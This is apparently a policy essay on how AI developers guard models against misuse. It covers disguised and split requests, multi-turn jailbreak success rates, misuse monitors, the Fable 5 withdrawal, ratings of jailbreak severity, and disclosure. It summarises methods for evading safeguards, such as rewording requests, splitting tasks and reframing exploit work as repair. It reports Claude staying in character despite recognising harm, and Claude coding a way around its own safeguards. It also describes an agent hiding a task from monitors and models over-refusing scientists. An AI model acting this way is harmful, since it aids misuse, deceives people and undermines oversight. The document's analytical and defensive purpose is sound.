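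Rewriting prompts into plainer language also has a theoretical limit. Ball and colleagues connect it to watermarks, hidden patterns that identify text as the work of a particular model. They prove that if a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, a hidden instruction can survive a filter that makes the same kind of edits. The proof again assumes a model built to look for such instructions, and nobody has yet fully proven that a watermark can resist editing.

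Screening the answers avoids much of this trouble, because an answer in plain English is readable however the user disguised the request. An output classifier would also process only about 3% of the text, based on a sample of Claude.ai traffic in which Sharma and colleagues found an average of about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output per exchange. The main drawback of output screening is that it may act too late. In their test of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the model gave away something harmful in 117 cases before the output classifier stopped it.

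An attacker can respond by getting the model to disguise its answer too. The instructions for the disguise are then visible to a classifier that reads the whole exchange, and the answer usually gets worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 that disguised both the request and the answer. The model's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. They took this difference as a sign that attackers could probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less. Zhu and colleagues also found that stronger Claude models lose less accuracy under jailbreaks, so screening answers alone is likely to give less protection as models improve.

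## Oblique requests, where understanding the words is not enough

Decoding an encoded request shows a model what the user is asking for, which is often enough to decide whether to refuse. An oblique request is already in ordinary language. A model can understand every word of a question about how a virus evades the immune system and still be unable to tell whether the user wants to make a vaccine or a weapon. The reviewers of the bird flu papers had the same difficulty, because the hazard depended on who would use the details.

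A little probability shows how far better reading can help. Let $M$ stand for a malicious user, $L$ for a legitimate one and $x$ for what the user writes. Then

$$\frac{P(M\mid x)}{P(L\mid x)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(L)}\times\frac{P(x\mid M)}{P(x\mid L)}.$$

The left side is the odds that the user is malicious, given the message. The first term on the right is those odds before reading the message, and the second is how many times as likely a malicious user is as a legitimate user to write it.

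Suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask about some topic is malicious. If malicious users write exactly what researchers write, the probability that a given user is malicious stays at 1 in 10,000 however well the model reads. If the message contains a clue that is 100 times as common among malicious users as among researchers, the probability rises to about 1%. Three independent clues of that strength would raise it to about 99%. Better reading therefore helps only when the message contains clues that a weaker model would miss.

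### Better models write better disguises

Attackers can use language models to remove the clues that a request is harmful. In *StealthGraph*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had four models reword plainly harmful requests in neutral specialist language. A rewording succeeded if it kept the harmful intent and got a harmful answer from a small Llama model. The success rate was 29% for Llama 3.1 70B, 25% for Qwen3 14B, 16% for Llama 3.1 8B and 13% for Gemma 3 27B.

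Zheng and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally do this better. The two Llama models fit that conclusion, but Gemma came last despite being nearly twice the size of Qwen. A model's tendency to refuse may matter as well as its skill, since the 70B Llama model had no safety training. Still, the result suggests that a general improvement in language ability helps the person writing the disguise as well as the model reading it.

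The team then sent 200 plain requests and 200 reworded ones to other models and tested whether Llama Guard 4, a classifier with 12 billion parameters, let them through.

| System | Plain requests that got through | Reworded requests that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Six older models, average | 15.2% | 61.6% |
| Three newer models, average | 5.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.5% | 52.0% |

On plain requests, the newer models (Qwen3.5-Plus, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) had a failure rate about two-thirds lower than that of the older ones, which included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap was only slightly larger on reworded requests. The newer models therefore seem harder to misuse in general, with little sign that they improved especially at seeing through specialist language. Capability and safety training could both have contributed.

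Refusal training on oblique requests helped a lot in the same study. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 200 harmful requests paired with refusals. The model still gave harmful answers to 55.5% of the most effective rewordings after training on a standard set of plainly worded requests, compared with 12.0% after training on reworded ones. The team checked the trained models' general knowledge but didn't report how often they refused harmless questions in the same specialist language, so the results don't rule out that the model simply learned to refuse requests containing technical vocabulary.

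### Splitting a task into harmless questions

Splitting a task can hide its purpose better than rewording it, because each question may be harmless by itself. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this helps an attacker. It introduces 50 multiple-choice biology questions that weak models usually got wrong and a safety-trained model refused. On its own, Qwen2.5 7B, a weak model without safeguards, did little better than guessing. Its performance rose by 35% when it could draw on a strong model's answers to innocuous questions.

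The strong model never had to answer the harmful question, so refusing that question didn't stop it from helping the weak model. The weak model's final accuracy ranged from 46% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong model to 81% with o3-mini. OpenAI's o3 is more capable than o3-mini, but the weak model scored lower with it, at 69%.

Splitting beat every conventional jailbreak on only two of the six strong models, GPT-4o and o3. On similar questions that a strong model was willing to answer, splitting gave worse results than asking directly. Its main advantage was that individual messages were harder to recognise as part of an attack. With only 50 questions, small differences between models mean little, and answering multiple-choice questions correctly is much easier than building a working weapon.

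Some real users work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes accounts the company had banned. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles, hiding what the software was for and splitting the work so that no single session revealed the full aim. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. In another case, a purchasing manager in Moscow used Claude to obtain goods for Russian government and defence customers. The individual requests, for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, looked ordinary.

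Sometimes no conversation contains the fact that would reveal the misuse. A Chinese company used Claude to play thousands of characters on its dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play service, and nothing in an exchange revealed the deception or how the company made money from it. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, for instance when a customer disclosed a serious illness, but Claude stayed in character. Better reading couldn't have uncovered the deception from these conversations, and it wouldn't have helped where Claude had already recognized the harm.

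### Five cases in biology

The hardest cases in Anthropic's report involve five biological research projects. The users worked in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its models and concealed their location to get access. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries, and said it wasn't claiming that anyone intended harm.

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The application suggested the researchers were civilians, but they planned to work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated further because of that combination, even though the classifier had already blocked every exchange. The company found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude through computers in the United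 States.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had presented the change as a way to reduce over-refusal. Claude evidently understood the programming task well enough to do it, but it apparently missed, or had no way to confirm, that the code would help people get around its own safeguards.

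The second case concerned how bird flu adapts to mammals. A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, weaker models with lighter safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models. Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. The more capable models were harder to misuse here because Anthropic had protected them more heavily.

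The classifiers didn't stop the third project, a grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour. The application's stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one.

In the last two cases, researchers used Claude to study venoms and redesign toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. The classifiers allowed nearly all of this because Anthropic designed them to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who similarly thought the chief danger from AI was that it could help less skilled attackers. However, all the people in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists.

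One of the toxin researchers told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain proteins vague in progress reports. This is suspicious, but scientists also keep unpublished work from their rivals. Anthropic closed the accounts in both cases for breaking its rules on location, so it could act without deciding what the research was for. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't allow the benefits of this kind of work while also preventing the harm, because the classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent.

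People who knew the evidence well described it very differently. Volz's New York Times story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who reviewed the report before publication. Weber called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company didn't know whether anyone meant to weaponise the research in the chikungunya project. Klein's description fits the published evidence better. Weber may be right about some of the researchers, but the report doesn't establish that he is.

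The users' secrecy is also weak evidence of malice. Even a harmless scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide their location to use Claude, so hiding it does little to distinguish malicious users there from legitimate ones. Anthropic's own search of 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions supports this. It found roughly 35 research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses.

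### Pressure over several turns

A user can also reveal a purpose gradually, or change the framing whenever a model refuses. In July 2026, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that researchers at the technology company Cisco had done this with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They got information about biological weapons from all three within five turns. The article doesn't give a success rate for biology or describe how useful the information would have been to an attacker.

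The article also mentions success rates of 8% to 88%, which are easy to mistake for results on biological weapons. They match those in a broader Cisco study from May, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which covered many kinds of harmful content, including hate speech and specialised advice. Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models from five companies. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and an average of about 466 attacks within longer conversations, where the attacker could adapt to earlier replies. The table shows six of the 15 models.

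| Model | Attack success rate, single prompts | Attack success rate, longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The models rank very differently in the two columns. GPT-5.4 looked almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts, but attacks in conversation succeeded against it more than twice as often. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models in conversation, even though a third of the single prompts worked against it.

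More capable models weren't consistently better protected. In longer conversations, GPT-5.4 had about twice the rate of its smaller versions, Mini (12.2%) and Nano (12.6%). Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of the five Claude models, 16.2%, although the differences were small. The clearest sign that thinking helps comes from Grok 4.1 Fast, whose rate halved when Conley and Chang turned on its reasoning mode and changed nothing else. This adds to the earlier evidence that time to consider a request can help a model refuse.

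These rates don't measure how often real users succeed, because Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters that companies may add to their products and deliberately included difficult prompts. Many topics had only five attacks per model. The rates are also per attack, and each conversation contained about five attacks, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher.

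### When scientists are the ones refused

A developer can reduce all these success rates by making a model refuse more, but the model will then also give legitimate researchers less help. Refusal rates vary widely between models. Noever and McKee (2025) put 512 scientific questions to four models in *Forbidden Science*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of them, Grok-2 20% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 10%, while a model from Mistral tried to answer every one.

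The questions were in plain language, so differences in reading ability probably don't explain such a wide range. The developers had evidently made different choices about risk. One reason for the study was that Claude had refused to discuss chemical methods of recycling plastic, on the grounds that the chemicals might also harm the environment.

The 73% isn't a rate of over-refusal, because a developer could reasonably want a model to refuse some of the questions. About 86% of them concerned controlled substances, and some asked how to make an illegal drug more potent. But Noever and McKee point out that a public database run by the US National Institutes of Health answers some of the refused questions in more detail than the models did. Refusing those questions inconveniences chemists and does little to prevent misuse.

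All four models are now old, and Anthropic has since reduced how often it blocks biology questions, but the problem remains. The Next Web reported that Claude's restrictions had blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. There is no reason to think that the safeguards misread the questions. Someone investigating an outbreak may need the same facts as someone hoping to cause one, and anyone can claim to work for the CDC.

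The same article describes the opposite error. After OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users began asking it about poisons and biological weapons. Experts who read some of the conversations said the information in them was dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned the accounts.

If legitimate and malicious users send identical messages, a model must either answer both groups or refuse both. Refusing both may be worthwhile for a question whose answer could help kill millions of people, but it would make no sense for most questions about plastic.

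### What a longer record can reveal

A model that sees more than one message has more clues. Brown and colleagues tested this on split tasks. They measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Llama Guard 3, a classifier with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.60 on individual messages from split tasks and 0.71 on conventional jailbreaks. Training it on examples of each raised those scores to 0.76 and 0.89. The team then gave detectors a short list of each user's most suspicious earlier messages.

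| Detector | AUC, single messages | AUC, with earlier messages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, after training | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model was worse at judging single messages but gained five times as much from seeing the earlier ones. This is good evidence that better reading can help against oblique requests when the model can see the earlier messages. It has to connect several innocent-looking questions and work out what they are for, which a small classifier seems to do poorly. A developer that uses small classifiers for everything may therefore miss much of the benefit.

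The test was easier than real monitoring in some ways, because Brown and colleagues simulated the users and assumed the provider could link every message to the right person. Even so, when harmful messages were a small part of a user's otherwise ordinary traffic, every detector they tried produced considerably more false alarms.

Showing a monitor more text may not be enough. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent spread a hidden task across a series of software changes. Monitors given more of the agent's history still missed the task, and only one that tracked suspicion as it built up caught it.

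An account record can also be misleading or incomplete. The account behind the smallpox-family application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A monitor that treated them as one person could mistake unrelated projects for a sinister pattern, or miss a real pattern among them. The chikungunya platform used a service that didn't retain the content of conversations, so Anthropic had less to examine. When an attacker combines models from several companies, or runs one privately, no company has the full record.

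Despite these gaps, Anthropic learned far more by reviewing accounts than it could have from single messages. It connected the Yemeni group's separate sessions to weapons programmes, and it traced one blocked grant application to a whole platform. Stronger models should make such investigations faster and more thorough. But in the biology cases, even detailed records mostly showed what the researchers were doing and where, and left their purpose uncertain. Anthropic therefore wants evidence from outside the conversation, such as checks on who users are and where they work.

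Sometimes even the user doesn't know the real purpose of a request. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them the programme's real goal. If one of them had asked a language model for help, an honest and complete explanation of the work would have sounded harmless.

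## What policy follows

Some misuse leaves no clue in the conversation, so a policy that relies only on reading requests well can't prevent all misuse. The table shows what each of the main policies changes and which kinds of disguise it helps against.

| Policy | What it changes | Encoded requests | Oblique requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit capability or release | What the model can read and do, or who can reach it | Helps | Helps, if it limits answers or users |
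| Refuse encoded input | Whether a filter blocks text it can't read | Helps | No effect |
| Make safeguards keep pace | Refusals, and what a filter can read and block | Helps | Helps where there are clues |
| Remove hazardous knowledge | How useful the answer is | Helps | Helps |
| Verify users | How many users are malicious | Helps | Helps |

### Limiting models and refusing encoded text

Developers would find it hard to keep a model bad at reading disguised text without also making it worse at translating, reading computer code and making sense of messy documents, all of which people want it to do. A model that reads poorly is also less likely to notice a harmful purpose behind an ordinary-looking question.

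Limiting release is more practical, because a developer can give a model to a few organisations first and look for problems before everyone has it. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the US government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later. The drawbacks are delay and favouritism. The think tank points out that a government that secretly chooses the early users could give its own party a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the opposition.

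Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported an administration official's view that any model at least as capable as Anthropic's Mythos should go through the government before release. A capability threshold is a sensible way to choose which models to examine, because a stronger model's harmful answers are more useful to an attacker. However, the UK AI Security Institute found little relationship between capability and robustness, so the threshold is a poor predictor of whether a model's safeguards will hold.

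Refusing all encoded input would block even requests in encodings that the developer has never seen, but it would also block programmers and biologists who have ordinary reasons for pasting in data. This policy makes more sense in a product whose users never need to send encoded text, such as a shop's customer-service assistant.

### Better safeguards and less hazardous knowledge

The evidence most clearly supports requiring safeguards to improve as the model does. Refusal training and monitoring seem to explain more of the difference between models than capability does, and a filter that can use the guarded model's own internal activity takes little compute to run. The remaining burden is mostly staffing and inconvenience. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved employees from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. It also began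 keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a change that Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes as bad for its relations with customers.

Over-refusal also hinders security professionals. Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created Microsoft's first programme of rewards for reporting bugs, complains of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from working. Moussouris argues that software flaws don't go away when a model refuses to look for them, and that attackers will keep looking. This is a good reason to measure over-refusal alongside every gain in safety, although it is weaker for biological weapons, where far fewer people need the blocked information for their jobs.

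Developers can also try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. This defence doesn't depend on recognising disguised requests, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept their unrelated abilities and resisted relearning the removed material when trained on up to 300 million tokens of it. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a filtered model with a search tool might recover much of what its developer removed.

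Filtering is less promising for cybersecurity, because a model that can write and repair software already has much of the knowledge an attacker needs. In biology, filtering could deprive vaccine researchers of a useful assistant. A stronger model might also work out some of the removed facts from the remaining data, and results from small models can't show how often that would happen.

### Verified access

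If a legitimate and a malicious user send identical messages, a model can treat them differently only if it has other information about them. Evžen Wybitul's 2025 paper *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes collecting that information in advance. A developer would verify facts such as a user's institution, and a classifier would sort the model's answers into risk categories such as virology. The user would see an answer only if their credentials matched its category. An approved virologist could then get help with viruses but not with explosives.

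Wybitul also suggested building the classifiers into the model as small specialised modules, partly because a weaker outside monitor could miss content the model can interpret. The paper is a high-level proposal and doesn't specify who should define the categories or how to check credentials.

Verification lowers the share of malicious users before anyone writes a message. Suppose again that one in 10,000 people who ask about a topic is malicious. If a check turned away 99% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the legitimate ones, only about one in 900,000 approved users would be malicious. These figures are invented, but few classifiers could match that reduction by reading messages that contain no clues about intent.

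Anthropic used a simpler version of this idea in November 2026. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, but organisations have to apply for the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.2. This approach sorts customers by product, whereas Wybitul would check each answer against the user's credentials.

The split also lets a developer block more in the public version without cutting off every expert. When Anthropic described Fable 5's safeguards in July, it classed penetration testing and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) as high-risk work that security professionals do every day. It planned to block such work on Fable until it could limit access to "known good actors".

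Credentials show who people are, but not what they intend to do. All the users in Anthropic's five biology cases were working scientists, so a check on profession alone would have approved them all. Approved accounts are also attractive to thieves and spies. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported in June that officials suspected a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear which group or how. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this with the company. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said it had revoked Mythos access in another case, which involved a global telecom company.

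Independent researchers, small firms and scientists in countries that a developer doesn't serve are the most likely to lose out. A large company's application process will tend to favour institutions the company already knows. Developers could reduce this harm by accepting references from professional bodies and letting rejected applicants appeal.

### Why open-weight models escape

Almost all of these policies depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and skip any identity check. The developer can't see their conversations, close their accounts or make them update the model. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

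Governments have little control over copies either. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that export controls work only where goods pass through physical chokepoints, such as inspections of numbered machines. Software has few such chokepoints. Moussouris adds in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that many foreign and open-weight models will match Fable and Mythos within months, and that US export controls can't reach them.

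A developer can decide not to publish a dangerous model, or it can filter the training data beforehand, which still gives some protection after publication. Someone with enough relevant text and computing power may be able to teach the model what the filter removed, but that takes more effort than switching off a classifier. Testers should therefore examine an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, because attackers will use that version.

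Keeping every strong model closed would seriously hinder research on how refusals work, and several of the experiments on filters and pruning would have been impossible without open models. A ban on open models in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to publish them. Open models are only months behind closed ones in some skills, so restricting a closed model mainly delays attackers, and defenders benefit only if they use that time to fix the systems that attackers would target.

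### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The first major test of US policy on jailbreaks came three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the release date several times and that nobody had objected. Within days, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable, but Anthropic disputed the claim, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The government acted on a different report.

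That report came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials that the company's researchers had got restricted information about cyberattacks out of Fable. Amazon's reason for testing the model is unclear, but Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked for Amazon's opinion. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

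On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unspecified threat to national security. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without government approval. The ban covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

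The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware quotes Sacks as saying the government acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic patched the flaw. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blames the company's reaction to the warning. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company hadn't refused to resolve the issue.

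Sacks and Anthropic also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said it revealed only a few simple, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

Moussouris, who read Amazon's paper after Anthropic shared it with her, sided with Anthropic. She says Fable declined a direct request for a security review but helped when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris thinks this was legitimate defensive work and that no developer could block it without making the model worse at fixing bugs. CyberScoop reported that she and dozens of other security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

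This request was entirely oblique, and a model better at reading disguised requests would have found no further clues.

The published evidence favours Anthropic's account of the jailbreak. In the company's later tests, three weaker models, including one from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced Fable's one exploit. The evidence isn't fully independent, because Anthropic ran these tests itself and chose the outside expert who read the paper. The government may also have had information it didn't publish.

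Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic said that Commerce Department testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, which bears out part of Moussouris's warning. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Access to Fable began returning on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

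The legal basis for the directive is uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the Commerce Department probably used a power to impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation, as it had previously done to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. But Anthropic's model never left its servers, and export rules haven't traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the rules to some remote access. Rozenshtein suggests that officials might treat dangerous answers as controlled technology. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review replies that the letter named the models and didn't mention individual answers.

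### Should any jailbreak lead to withdrawal?

The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable is the same model with more safeguards. On the first day, nobody could be sure that a narrow jailbreak wouldn't lead to a broader one. A developer can restore a model after a false alarm, but a successful attack on a hospital or power grid may do permanent damage.

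Those arguments support a short pause while experts reproduce the jailbreak, but not a rule that any jailbreak is enough to withdraw a model, because every leading model would fail. The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has examined, whereas the jailbreak Amazon reported was narrow. Anthropic warned that such a rule would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the institute's test results support the warning.

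Withdrawal also helps only as much as the jailbreak adds to what attackers already have. If $V_J$ is the value of the jailbroken model to an attacker and $V_A$ is the value of the best alternative, withdrawing the model prevents at most

$$\max(0,\;V_J - V_A).$$

If Anthropic's tests are right, the difference for the Amazon jailbreak was close to zero. It could be much larger for a universal jailbreak that exposed all of Mythos's abilities, and then even a long withdrawal might be justified.

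Nolan quotes a member of parliament who said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable before it disappeared. European politicians cited the episode as a reason to stop depending on American AI. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warned that the episode could make developers less open with the government. That may be the most important long-term harm, because a company that fears losing its main product has a reason to discourage people from looking for jailbreaks.

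Better checks on users would have allowed a narrower response. The government's order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to cut off Americans too because it couldn't tell the two groups apart. Even with perfect checks, the order would have excluded foreign employees who might have been needed to fix the problem.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Two proposals from the summer of 2026 are meant to replace arguments about whether a jailbreak exists with a measurement of how serious it is. CNAS published one while Fable was still offline. Anthropic published the other, the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, after Fable came back online. Anthropic has worked on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Each proposal has four axes, which overlap but aren't identical.

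| Question | CNAS | CJS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help, compared with what is already available? | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Universality | Breadth of capability gain |
| Does it last through long conversations and work by agents? | Depth | No separate axis |
| How much effort turns it into an attack? | No separate axis | Ease of weaponization |
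| How many people can obtain it? | Diffusion | Discoverability |

Depth matters more as people use models for longer tasks. CNAS notes that the AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. Anthropic had reported this in the document released with the model. That finding seems more worrying than Amazon's, at least on depth, although it didn't cause the withdrawal.

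The CJS scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that provides no capability gain automatically gets a 0. For all others, Anthropic adds the scores on the four axes to get a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix, but can't lower it.

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on what other tools can do at the time. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today it would score 0, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

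Judging a jailbreak's severity against the help attackers can get from other models is sensible for deciding whether to withdraw one model, but it creates a problem across the industry. If one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, the same failure in every other model is rated less severe, and each company could call its own jailbreaks minor because attackers can go elsewhere. A regulator should therefore also record how dangerous the help is in absolute terms, and give the most scrutiny to whichever model sets the baseline.

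Another drawback of adding up the scores is that high scores for ease and discoverability can partly offset a low score for capability gain. Anthropic also has a conflict of interest when it rates its own failures. It says its scale would have given the Amazon jailbreak a 0. That score may well be right, but a company shouldn't be the only judge of how serious its failures are.

CNAS would give more of that job to the government. It wants the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks, try them on other companies' models and rate each jailbreak. Depending on the rating, the response would range from a patch to, in the worst cases, the loss of public access. Officials could also limit access to verified users or help likely targets strengthen their defences. Under this process, officials would probably have compared Fable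 with weaker models before sending the letter.

### Reporting jailbreaks

Governments can rate only the jailbreaks they hear about, and researchers often have no good way to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to do so. For chemical, biological and nuclear risks, both companies require researchers to be accepted into a reward programme and sign an agreement that can keep their findings secret indefinitely. The agreements don't clearly allow researchers to warn another company with the same weakness.

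Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper emailed evidence of a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address and got only an automatic reply. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Users can't describe a method through these buttons and have no assurance that anyone will act on their feedback.

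Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open, but it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a secrecy agreement, tell other affected companies and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic treats cyber and biological jailbreaks so differently because of government pressure.

In August 2026, developers were asked to make four changes immediately. Their secrecy agreements should keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential, but let researchers tell governments and other affected developers about a jailbreak, and publish a general account once it is fixed or a set period has passed. Developers should publish the standards they use to rate jailbreaks, ideally with an independent appeal. They should accept reports all year and across many kinds of harm. They should also regularly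 exchange data on jailbreaks and fixes through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that already has an agreement for this.

In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, rate them consistently, warn every affected developer and the relevant agencies at once, and allow a limited time for repairs before publication. It would also pay researchers from a fund supplied by the developers and publish how quickly each developer fixed its models. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process.

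Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, so he has both relevant expertise and an interest in more outside testing. The main practical difficulty is that a jailbreak is often harder to fix than a software bug, because a developer who blocks one wording of a request may leave many others that still work. Publishing a jailbreak after a fixed delay could then help attackers who know how to vary it. For an open-weight model, the developer may have no way to fix existing copies.

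Liability could also discourage developers from cooperating. A company that acknowledges a report creates a record that someone might later use to show negligence. A law could address this by protecting companies that fix reported flaws quickly and penalizing those that ignore reports. Even with those difficulties, the current system seems worse, because a researcher who can't safely report a jailbreak may publish it online or sell it.

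### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most direct legal duties. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test their models against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. These duties still apply if the developer publishes the model's weights.

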